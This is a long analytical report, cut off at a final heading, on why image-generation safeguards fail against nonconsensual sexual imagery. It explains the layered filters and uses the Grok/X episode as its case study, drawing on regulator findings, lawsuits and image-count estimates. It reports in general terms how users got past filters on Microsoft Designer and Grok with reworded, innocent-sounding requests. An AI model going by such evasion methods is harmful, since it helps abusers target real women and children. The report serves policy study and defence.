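# Why image generation safeguards fail against mass nonconsensual sexual imagery

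## Image generators, their safeguards and the abuse they are meant to prevent

AI image generators produce pictures from written descriptions or alter existing photographs according to written instructions. Since 2017, people have used them to make sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls, who did not consent. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that in the weeks after December 2025, users of the social network X made millions of sexualized images of real people with Grok, the site's built-in chatbot.

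Companies that run image generators generally forbid people from using them to make nonconsensual sexual imagery. They also use safeguards, which are measures in the model, the product or the platform meant to stop people from making or spreading prohibited images. Understanding why those safeguards failed requires knowing roughly how a generator works and how little information each safeguard can use.

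### How a model makes a picture

Many image generators work by removing noise. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, from the German company Black Forest Labs. During training, the developers take a picture x with accompanying text and mix the picture with random noise ε to get (1 − t)x + tε, where t is the proportion of noise, from 0 (only the picture) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture, t and the text, and has to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. After enough training, it can make this prediction for mixtures that were not in its training.

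To make a new picture, the program runs the exercise backwards. It starts from pure static, works out which direction leads towards more static, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. The text steers every step, so the static gradually turns into a picture that fits the words. An ordinary run takes 50 to 250 passes through the network. Further training can cut that number, and FLUX.1 Kontext makes an image of about a million pixels in three to five seconds.

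Other models build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence word by word. The image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o works this way, according to an addendum to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards.

### How editing differs from generation

A generator that works from text alone can draw a recognizable person only if it has learned that person's face from its training images, which mostly limits it to celebrities. Image editing removes that limit because the user supplies a photo of the person.

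FLUX.1 Kontext uses the same network to generate images from text and to edit photographs. To edit a photograph, the user uploads it and types an instruction. The program converts the photograph into the same kind of compressed units as the picture under construction and gives the network both sets together, with position labels to tell them apart. The network can therefore use the original face at every step as it turns static into a finished image. If the user uploads nothing, the network generates from the text alone. Users can also edit the result again, so they can reach a large change through several small ones.

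Batifol and colleagues present keeping a person's appearance consistent through such a series as a main strength of their model. To measure this, they used face-recognition software to turn the face before and after an edit into lists of numbers, then compared the lists. Their model preserved faces better than its competitors. People who retouch family pictures or product photographs want this consistency, but it also means that an abusive edit shows an identifiable person and that one ordinary photograph is enough to make it. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), someone can now turn a single picture of a clothed person into a nude one within minutes. OpenAI listed the transformation of uploaded images among the new risks of its GPT-4o generator.

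The range of victims has widened. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) reviewed deepfake incidents from 2022 to 2026 and counted intimate images made by victims' peers among the dominant harms. Raza argues that detection researchers had instead prepared for faked footage of public figures.

### One request through the layers

A user of a commercial service might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a sexualized version. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, described the main technical defenses against such requests, and large services combine several of them.

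The earliest safeguard is to remove sexual material from the training pictures before the model is built. Developers find this material with classifiers, which are models that label an item as allowed or prohibited, and they expect a model trained without nudity to draw it badly. Large public collections need this filtering. Ding and colleagues cite findings of pornography, nonconsensual images or known child abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION-400M and ImageNet, three datasets widely used in AI research. But because the filter applies only to training pictures, it can't control who appears in a photograph that a user supplies, such as one of a colleague.

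Developers can also change the model itself. Black Forest Labs trained a version of FLUX.1 Kontext to prevent sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Researchers are working on a related method, concept erasure, which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer renders a chosen subject, such as nudity or a particular celebrity; *VisualErase* (2026) is a recent example. Both methods change the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so certain pictures become harder to produce regardless of who is asking or why.

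OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the order of checks in a large service. A language model first screens the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. If the request passes, a monitoring model examines the text and the uploaded photograph together, because a harmless photograph and a mild instruction can combine to produce an abusive edit. At this point the software has the photograph and the request, but not the name of the woman pictured or any information about whether she consents to the edit.

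The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user receives it. This check can catch an explicit picture generated from an innocent-sounding prompt, but it can use only what the picture shows.

A service can also review an account's requests over several weeks, which may show a pattern that no single request does, and cap how many images the account can make each day. OpenAI reports that it monitors use both live and afterward, with extra evaluations for risks to minors, but it explicitly describes suspending accounts only for biological misuse. Software has to make nearly all of these decisions because there are so many images. The Next Web reported OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion a week, or about 5,000 a second. A check that wrongly blocked one image in a thousand would block more than 3 million a week, which a company has a commercial reason to avoid.

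If the picture gets through and the user posts it, the remaining safeguard is the platform's moderation. Moderators can use information the image service lacked, including the caption, the replies, the account's history and perhaps a complaint from the woman depicted. They can also check uploads against a database of perceptual hashes, which are short codes used to find visually similar copies of known images, but a newly made picture has no hash in the database. OpenAI adds metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, which help establish that a picture came from AI but not whether the person shown consented to it.

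Moderation used to be quite separate from the other layers of safeguards. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps in the older process: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photograph of the target, making the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, but Grok on X combined all four into one public reply.

Many of these safeguards no longer apply when someone downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run and change. The checks on requests and outputs are separate programs on a company's servers, and people who run the model on their own computers don't have to include them. There is no account to suspend, and only the computer's speed limits how many images a user can make. The effects of filtered training data and of changes to the model remain in the downloaded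 copy, but the user can weaken them with further training.

Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point out that developers often ask people for contact details and agreement to a use policy before they download a model. This records who downloaded the model but enforces nothing afterwards. Platforms can still moderate the resulting images, but only if the images are posted there. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, base their criticism of the NIST approach on this gap. They identify open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 "nudifying" programs, which are designed to turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images, and argue that the usual methods of governing synthetic content fail to control them.

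### What counts as abuse

Image-based sexual abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without that person's consent. The British legal scholars McGlynn and Rackley (2017) developed the concept in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* to replace "revenge porn". They objected that the older label focuses on the perpetrator's motive, which may be money, amusement or control over a partner rather than revenge. They also argued that the word "porn" suggests the person shown had a choice, and that it had led legislators to ask whether an image was pornographic rather than whether it was abusive. They included digitally altered photographs from the start, because the person shown is likely to suffer many of the same harms whether or not the picture is genuine.

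On this account, nudity is a poor test of abuse. A nude photograph in a pornographic magazine is sexual but not abusive, because the model posed for publication. A naked selfie becomes abuse when the partner who received it passes it on. A picture taken up a woman's skirt on a bus is abuse even if she is wearing underwear. The wrong is exploiting someone's sexual identity against their will, which puts it alongside other sexual offenses that also depend on consent. Agreeing to a photograph, or to showing it to one person, is not consent to anything else that people might do with it.

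Nicola Henry, an Australian scholar of sexual violence, had worked with Anastasia Powell on a closely related concept, "image-based sexual exploitation". McGlynn and Rackley chose "abuse" because they thought it conveyed the harm better. Henry and McGlynn later wrote a book on the subject with other colleagues. Its publisher, Routledge, lists a chapter on "the missing culture of consent" and the social norms around sharing images.

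Scholars agree less about how broad the category should be. In 2017 McGlynn and Rackley preferred "sexual" to "intimate" because they thought "intimate" might be too broad. McGlynn, in *Image-Based Abuse*, now refers to taking, sharing, soliciting or creating intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. Blum-Dumontet (2026), in *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws*, would go further. Drawing on research in Pakistan and its diaspora, Blum-Dumontet reports that a photograph of a woman without her usual hijab, or sitting beside a man who is not her husband, can end a marriage, a career or a life. A nudity filter would not block these photographs.

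Nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII, can come from a camera or a model. Synthetic NCII depicts a real person and is made or altered with AI. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists half a dozen competing terms for overlapping things. Mai and colleagues reserve NCII for adults and require that the person be real and identifiable. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, shows the sexual abuse of someone under eighteen. It is never consensual, and some legal definitions include wholly synthetic pictures in which no real child appears. Studies that count images often use a looser category, the sexualized image, which depends on what a picture shows, regardless of consent.

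### Consent lies outside the picture

If missing consent defines the abuse, a safeguard has to detect that consent is missing, but neither the request nor the picture shows whether the person pictured has consented. A woman trying on swimwear might upload her own holiday photograph and ask to see herself in a bikini. A colleague might copy the same photograph from her social media page and type the same instruction without her consent. Only the colleague's request is abusive, but the service receives the same file and the same kind of request from both people, and returns much the same picture.

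Researchers who have time to study such images face the same difficulty. Fontana and colleagues could not establish consent in the Grok conversations they collected. They found 57 requests in the first person and 1,469 in the third, which suggests that most requests were for images of someone other than the user, but the wording of a request does not prove who is in a photograph or what that person agreed to. It can also be unclear whether the person is identifiable, which an image must meet to count as NCII. Mai and colleagues found that existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness has to be. An edited photograph usually keeps the likeness of the person in the original, but whether a fully generated face depicts a real person may be disputed.

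CSAM is simpler to classify in one respect, because no child can consent. A classifier has to judge only whether the picture is sexual and whether the person looks under eighteen. It may get either judgment wrong, but the picture contains the evidence for both.

For depictions of adults, services rely on substitutes for consent. OpenAI prohibits users of its video generator, Sora 2, from using another person's likeness without permission, and acknowledges that some misuse depends on context and requires additional information. At the launch in September 2025, the company also restricted uploads of images that show a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. This blunter rule avoids the question of consent, but it also prevents ordinary edits of people's own photographs, which are a large part of what an image editor is for.

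Fame is another substitute. *VisualErase* describes asking a commercial GPT-based service, in September 2026, to disguise the singer Taylor Swift's face in a photograph. The service blocked the result, then blocked a reworded request under a rule about public figures. Two attempts are only an anecdote, but they illustrate how the substitute can err. The rule stopped a harmless edit that would have protected a famous woman's privacy, and no rule about public figures will cover the classmates and acquaintances in Raza's incidents.

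The text accompanying an image sometimes reveals that the subject did not consent. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) describes Reddit posts in which the poster mentions that the subject does not know about the picture, asks strangers to identify her, or refers to a leak or a hacked account. A platform's moderators can read such remarks, but an image generator usually receives none, and posters who don't make them leave no such evidence.

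### From face swaps to the Taylor Swift images

Ding and colleagues recount that in December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of female celebrities with a face-swapping model. Their forum, r/deepfakes, gave the technique its name and had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned it in February 2018 and tightened its rules on "involuntary pornography". Many members moved to a dedicated website that hosted the material and offered technical help. This was an early case of displacement, in which abusers move to another tool or site when one blocks them.

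Face swapping at that time took skill and many pictures of the target. DeepNude, an app from 2019, required neither, and it had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. Far more capable models followed in the 2020s. Some, such as Stable Diffusion, had open weights, and other people made thousands of retrained versions of them to produce sexual images. Meanwhile, large companies put image generators into consumer products.

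Microsoft Designer, which made pictures from text, was one of these. In late January 2024, sexual AI images of Taylor Swift spread from the message board 4chan and the messaging service Telegram to X, where a single post drew more than 45 million views before its removal. The research firm Graphika traced the images to a 4chan community. The technology news site 404 Media reported that members of a Telegram group had used Designer and found ways around its filters. They did not need a photograph of Swift, because a model can learn her face from its training pictures.

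X blocked searches for Swift's name on January 27 and restored them two days later, while users kept reposting the pictures there and on other platforms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible", and the company changed Designer's text-to-image model to prevent further abuse after the pictures had drawn tens of millions of views. The change did not affect other companies' image generators.

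## The Grok episode: the timeline and the companies' own records

X added image generation to Grok in August 2024, seven months after the Taylor Swift pictures spread across the site. By the end of 2025, users were publicly getting Grok to sexualize photographs of private individuals.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), published by Canada's privacy regulator in June 2026, gives the fullest account of how this happened. PIPEDA is the country's privacy law for private companies. The regulator questioned X Corp., which runs the platform, and xAI, which develops Grok. Both had belonged to one holding company since March 2025, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX became its parent in February 2026. The investigators relied on the companies' written answers and public material, so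 the record of dates and safeguards is largely the companies' own account.

### From text prompts to other people's photographs

Grok's first image generator used another company's model and was available only in the version of Grok built into X. In December 2024, xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, and also offered it in a separate Grok app and website. In March 2025, the company extended image generation to @Grok, an account on X that replies when a user tags it in a conversation. About a month later, @Grok could also edit photographs.

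Press reports in May 2025 described users getting @Grok to undress women in public replies. In June, an X post drawing attention to the practice got more than 27 million views, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One person who worked with the image generator told the reporters that requests to "undress" someone were frequent from that spring, and that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. That figure is one person's estimate, and xAI did not answer the newspaper's questions. The June post is firmer evidence that the abuse was public knowledge six months before it became a crisis.

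In July 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at editing, especially at preserving the face in the original photograph. On August 15, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate it, citing an xAI employee's remark that it could "do nudity". In a follow-up letter, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), the federation said that in August the feature was part of a standalone app with some obstacles to using real people's photos. According to the Canadian regulator's timeline, Grok Imagine was in every version of Grok from July. Both accounts may be right, since xAI uses the name for both the model and a part of its app.

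On December 23 and 24, xAI rolled out an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including those in other people's posts. Clicking it took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it on X. Siddiqui and colleagues say December was when anyone with an account became able to make AI pictures. According to the Canadian timeline, though, @Grok had already been editing photographs for about eight months, so the button made an existing ability easier to find.

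### Making and publishing in one reply

When people use the chatbot inside X or the standalone app, only they see the picture unless they share a link to it. Users can also reply to a photograph on X, tag @Grok and type an instruction. The software then edits the image and automatically posts the result in the same conversation, where anyone who can view the conversation can see it.

With Grok, a user could complete the four steps that Fontana and colleagues distinguished by typing one sentence beneath the victim's own post. The image was published as soon as it was made, leaving no time for the user to reconsider or a moderator to intervene. Because hash matching misses newly made pictures, xAI's own filters were the main barrier before publication. X's moderators mostly dealt with pictures that other people had already seen.

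Each request appeared next to its result, so readers could also see which instructions worked and copy them. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, Salvaggio (2026) noted that anyone could browse the pictures by opening Grok's profile on X and scanning its replies and media.

The arrangement also meant that an account belonging to the developer published the pictures that members of the public requested. xAI, which operates the @Grok account, told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the account is "in many ways" like any other user account on X, but ordinary account holders decide what to post. In a January 2026 letter to xAI, 35 attorneys general drew attention to the link between Grok and X. *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Kelley Drye), a law firm's summary of the letter, describes Grok as unique in its connection to a social platform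 with a huge user base.

The reason for the surge's timing is less clear. The Canadian regulator found that the complaints mainly concerned @Grok, and took this as a sign that the edit button had increased the risk on X. But the button led to the standalone website, not to @Grok. It may have alerted users to image editing in general, and a few conspicuous public examples may then have encouraged others to try it, but the regulator did not establish how the button led to the surge.

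### From the crisis protocol to the restrictions

X Corp. told the regulator that it started its crisis protocol on December 28, shortly after it became aware of public concern, and began working on the problem with xAI. Both companies said they immediately ran "sweeps" to find abusive pictures and the requests that produced them.

On the same day, according to the regulator, @Grok posted an apology for a sexualized picture of two girls, whose ages it put at 12 to 16. Ars Technica, in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), reported that a user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology. As of January 2, the site could find no official acknowledgment of the problem from xAI, X's safety team or Musk. The apology was not a company statement, and it is poor evidence of what anyone at the company knew, because a chatbot can produce an apology on request.

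Journalists who asked about the pictures at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", The Associated Press reported in *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). By January 7, X's safety team had said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Musk joined the trend on December 31 by posting a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to PhillyVoice. In January, he wrote that heavy growth in Grok's use was slowing its responses.

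xAI introduced the first technical restrictions on January 8, eleven days after the crisis protocol began. The company says it stopped @Grok from responding to requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, including attempts to get around the rules. On the same day, it limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. The press reported this limit on January 9, and critics objected that the company was now charging for the abuse.

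The companies told the Canadian regulator that on January 14 xAI extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to the standalone app, for all users, including subscribers. Publicly, according to DW, they announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The company also announced a geoblock, which would stop users from generating such pictures in places where the law forbids them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app afterwards.

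X Corp. issued stricter guidance to its safety staff on January 16 and 22. In March, it told the regulator that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The regulator gave the claim little weight because X Corp. had not said what total had halved, and xAI had supplied no figures for the standalone app.

The companies' other numbers were no more useful. X Corp. reported removing 126 posts by March 6 in response to complaints from users in Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users the previous spring. That figure counts only posts removed after complaints, which may be a tiny share of the pictures people made. When asked for its own breakdown, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one. Without one, the company could not show how much its measures had reduced the abuse. Even a good count of @Grok's output would not easily separate the effects of the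 block and the subscription limit, because both took effect on the same day.

### What the companies assessed before launch

Both companies had written privacy impact assessments, which describe how a product uses personal information and what could go wrong. The Canadian regulator obtained details of these assessments, which are the best available evidence of what the companies had foreseen.

X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the December 2024 model. It did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model's release and more than two months after the crisis began. In the update, X Corp. argued that the events of late December showed that its incident response worked well. The regulator disagreed, citing the delay of more than ten days and the potentially millions of pictures.

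xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It explained that @Grok involved no new processing of data and merely gave people another way to reach two existing services, the generation of content and its posting on X. The regulator accepted the point about data processing. It nevertheless concluded that @Grok needed its own assessment, because a picture posted to a public conversation affects the person shown differently from one that only the requester sees. This disagreement helps explain how a serious hazard could escape a formal review. A reviewer who asks only whether the company will handle data in a new way will find nothing new in @Grok, even though its audience is entirely different.

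xAI had not overlooked sexual abuse altogether. Its assessment mentioned that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its existing safeguards, xAI relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in. Abusers would then probably need an account, which the company could ban. On this basis, it rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk.

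The regulator criticized xAI for not considering what would happen if many users did this at once. Banning accounts is a reasonable way to deal with a few determined offenders who want to stay hidden. But on X, people were making requests publicly from accounts they already had, and the risk of losing those accounts clearly did not deter enough of them.

The companies also said that technical safeguards were in place before the crisis. xAI had filters on requests and outputs, including classifiers that detected words such as "child", and it checked images against hash lists of known CSAM. Its use policy banned the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of a person's likeness. These measures have gaps when the user supplies a photograph. Someone editing a photo of a child doesn't need to type "child", and a ban on pornographic depictions may not clearly cover a photo of a woman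 edited to show her in a bikini. xAI also told the regulator that it moderated content, but the regulator concluded from the volume of abuse that the safeguards as a whole were insufficient.

### X's risk reports to the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. According to *The Commission Moves on Grok* (MediaLaws), they must also do a separate assessment before introducing a feature that significantly alters those risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had neither mentioned nor assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports.

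The omission matters most in X's third report. X submitted its first report in 2023, before Grok could make images, and its second in August 2024, the month Grok gained that ability. The third (X, 2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025, when Grok gained its first image generator, then Aurora, then public image editing through @Grok.

X discussed generative AI in the third report, but as something happening elsewhere. It wrote that the "general uptake" of AI tools made illegal images more likely and that people might then spread them on its platform. It also said all its products went through safety checks before deployment. For CSAM, it reported that no particular incident had changed the risk over the year and rated the remaining risk "low".

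X's method helps explain that rating. X estimated the likelihood of a harm from the number of accounts and posts it had acted against. It estimated severity from the harm's gravity, reach and reversibility, using the volume of user reports as a rough guide to reach. It combined likelihood and severity into an "inherent" risk, then multiplied that by a score for the strength of its controls to get the "residual" risk. CSAM had a high inherent risk, but its residual risk was low because X judged its controls well managed.

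Nearly all of these inputs describe the past, so a new feature adds nothing to the score until people have started to misuse it. A platform that leaves a product out of the assessment can miss even the early reports of misuse. The annual exercise reflected X's services as of about June 30, 2025, so it could not have covered the December button. That button should have been assessed in a review before launch, and the European Commission is investigating whether X carried one out for Grok, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*.

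Whether X broke the law by leaving Grok out of its self-assessment depends partly on the meaning of "related systems", which platforms must assess along with their own service but which the law doesn't define. The research center CREATe reads the term broadly and considers generative AI bots to be obviously algorithmic systems, a category the law names. Vergnolle concludes that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. She also warns that self-assessment can't work well if platforms decide which products to include.

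### Adversarial users or unassessed risks

The companies attribute the abuse to their users. They told the Canadian regulator that in the days after the edit button appeared, "adversarial users" began using innocent-sounding words to get around the safeguards. Musk spoke of "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts and said that the company fixed such bugs immediately. The companies argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, because users decide to make each picture and do so for personal or artistic purposes. The companies said they had never intended Grok to produce sexualized deepfakes.

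Malicious users cannot by themselves explain why the safeguards failed, because safeguards exist to deal with people who want to break the rules. Some users did disguise their requests, and those who asked for the pictures were responsible for asking. But users had been making such requests since the spring, months before December, and if the worker who spoke to the Washington Post is right about the 90 percent, they rarely needed to disguise anything. xAI had also anticipated malicious use in its own assessment.

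The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada held the companies accountable too. It reasoned that an AI image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information even if the scene never happened. It concluded that companies need the person's express consent for sexual images because these are highly sensitive, people who post a vacation photograph don't expect anyone to turn it into one, and the harm can be serious. X Corp. and xAI acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining this consent. They maintained that obtaining it was the users' responsibility, but the regulator answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

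The regulator also asked whether a reasonable person would find the companies' conduct appropriate. It accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not one that could make nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes, and it judged that the harm clearly outweighed the benefit. In its view, the companies could have built in safeguards from the start at comparable cost and still given users a useful tool. That is plausible, but the regulator supported it with general reasoning about early planning, not tests or figures.

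The regulator conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a general-purpose platform, for much the same reason that an image filter can't detect consent. But it argued that a company that can't check consent needs safeguards strong enough to prevent sexualized deepfakes altogether.

The companies and the regulator could both be right about the facts. Users may have been looking for ways around the filters while xAI had failed to consider how many would try. They disagree about who was responsible for preventing the result. The regulator's findings on that question rest on Canadian privacy law alone, and the companies reject them.

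### Whether weak safeguards were a choice

In lawsuits filed on November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon went further, alleging that the companies had deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. The news site The Record, in *State AGs sue SpaceX* (2026), quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The 35 attorneys general had used similar words in their letter that January.

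Virginia's lawsuit relies partly on material that xAI published. *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2026) lists several examples. xAI advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. According to the lawsuit, Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions, directed it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Virginia says most major developers designed their products to refuse sexualized images, but Musk's companies declined to. It also says that restricting image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways around the limits.

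The former employees who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues said xAI was under pressure to grow. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he pressed the company to make Grok more popular and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to it. Staff who labeled training material were earlier told to skip sexual content so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer, those instructions had changed, and one worker on the image generator learned that labeling AI nudes was acceptable.

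Two of the newspaper's sources said that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. In early December, a few weeks before the edit button appeared, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced they were leaving.

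If these accounts are accurate, people inside the companies knew about the danger, so simple ignorance is a poor explanation. But the accounts don't show that anyone wanted the abuse. The safety team's stated job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and other staff at xAI and X also had safety duties, so the team's size doesn't reflect all the companies' safety work. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. But the scandal had already made Grok famous by then, and the company could have profited from the abuse without planning it.

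The states' case also has less independent support than the number of accusers suggests. OPB notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so the complaints and the newspapers may agree because they share sources. The Canadian regulator made no finding that the companies had weakened their safeguards to win users. Either carelessness or a deliberate strategy could have led to a small safety team, missing assessments and permissive instructions. Determining which it was would require evidence of what managers said when they made the decisions, and no court has yet tested the states' allegations. SpaceX and X did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the lawsuits. Focal News, in *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026), later reported the company's position that it condemns such content and will pursue bad actors.

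It is also hard to tell from a single episode which weakness did the most damage. Between March and December 2025, xAI added public image generation, public editing, a model that preserved faces better and a button on other people's pictures, all under the same permissive rules and with the same small team. There is no otherwise identical Grok that lacked just one of these to compare it with. But @Grok had been editing photographs for eight months before the surge, and the better model had been available for five, so neither was enough on its own to cause it.

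The Grok case shows that a large company's product can publish sexualized pictures of real people in enormous numbers even when the company has a use policy, keyword classifiers, hash matching and written privacy assessments. We can't tell from the Grok records whether another developer's filters would have worked if it had attached its image editor to a public account on X.

### What the Canadian regulator asked for

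The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada upheld its complaints against both companies. Its most drastic recommendation was to suspend Grok Imagine in all their products until they could show that their safeguards prevented sexualized deepfakes. The companies declined because they disagreed with the findings and argued that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary.

By then, xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of pictures of minors. It had barred nonpaying users from the Imagine section of the standalone app and limited what they could make in its chat section. It was also testing a system that would consider the context of a request, which might catch instructions whose individual words look harmless.

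The regulator welcomed these steps but wanted evidence that they worked. It observed that the companies had described what the safeguards "will improve" or aimed to improve, but had not shown what the safeguards had already prevented. It therefore classed the complaint as unresolved in June 2026.

The companies did agree to the other recommendations. Within six months, they are to develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image generators and other new products, and to document that they regularly look for sexualized deepfakes rather than waiting for an incident. An independent auditor is to examine the safeguards in all three versions of Grok every year until the problem is fully resolved. The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards and removal systems perform. xAI had been unable to supply such statistics for the standalone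 app.

In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Philippe Dufresne said the companies should have put these protections in place before launch. He also called for the power to issue binding orders and financial penalties, and for a law requiring companies to assess how high-risk products affect privacy.

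## How many images were made: samples of Grok's public output

X Corp. and xAI gave the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada no usable count of the sexual images that Grok made. The available figures come from journalists, nonprofits and academics who collected the @Grok account's public posts. Their estimates of the share that was sexual range from 3 to 85 percent, mostly because they counted different things in different weeks.

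### Counts from the surge

The first large sample came from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. On January 2, its researcher Paul Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok had posted from December 25 to January 1, without selecting for content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to label the apparent age and gender of anyone shown, and whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini (*Grok Unleashed*, 2026). By these labels, 53 percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

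Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analyzed the account's output for 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, which comes to roughly 161,000 in the day. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a fuller text of the article, adds that Oh classed 85 percent of Grok's images as sexualized. The other top five websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. Some later coverage misreported Oh's count, including Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, which gives 6,700 as the total for the whole day.

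New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, measured @Grok's total image output using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Its output rose fourteenfold, to an average of about 490,000 images a day. A chart caption in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* puts the daily peak at nearly 600,000.

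The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, about 15 percent of the week's output at that average rate. One model found the images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. After checking a selection by hand, the reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts were sexualized images of women. Applying that share to 4.4 million posts gives 1.8 million such images.

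*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports the highest total, about 3 million sexualized images posted by @Grok between December 29 and January 8, an average of 190 a minute. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images the account posted in that period. The Center counted photorealistic images as sexualized if they showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized.

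The two totals for all images agree well. The center's total is about 200,000 higher, and its window began two days earlier than the newspaper's, which is consistent with a surge that was just beginning. Oh's figures agree less well with these totals. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 percent of the output, Oh saw about 190,000 images that day, well under half the newspaper's daily average. Oh's collection may have missed many posts, so it is safer to treat the hourly count as a minimum.

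### How far off the 3 million could be

With a random sample of 20,000, the 65 percent figure has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way, or about 30,000 images in the total.

Labeling mistakes could matter more. The center reports that its tool had an F1 score of 95 percent, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that belong in the category, with recall (R), the share of images in the category that the tool flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and the true number of images is the flagged number multiplied by P/R. If precision and recall are both 95 percent, the mistakes cancel out and the total stays at 3 million. Precision of about 90 percent with perfect recall gives the same F1 score, but the true total would then be 2.7 million. If the two values were reversed, it would be 3.3 million. Errors of this size would not change the scale of the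 estimate, provided the tool did as well on the sample as it did when the center tested it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate included images of any photorealistic person in its total of 3 million, although news reports and even academic papers often describe them as images of real people. Its researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so the total includes an unknown number of images of invented people, photographs that were already sexualized, and pictures that people requested of themselves.

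### Images of children

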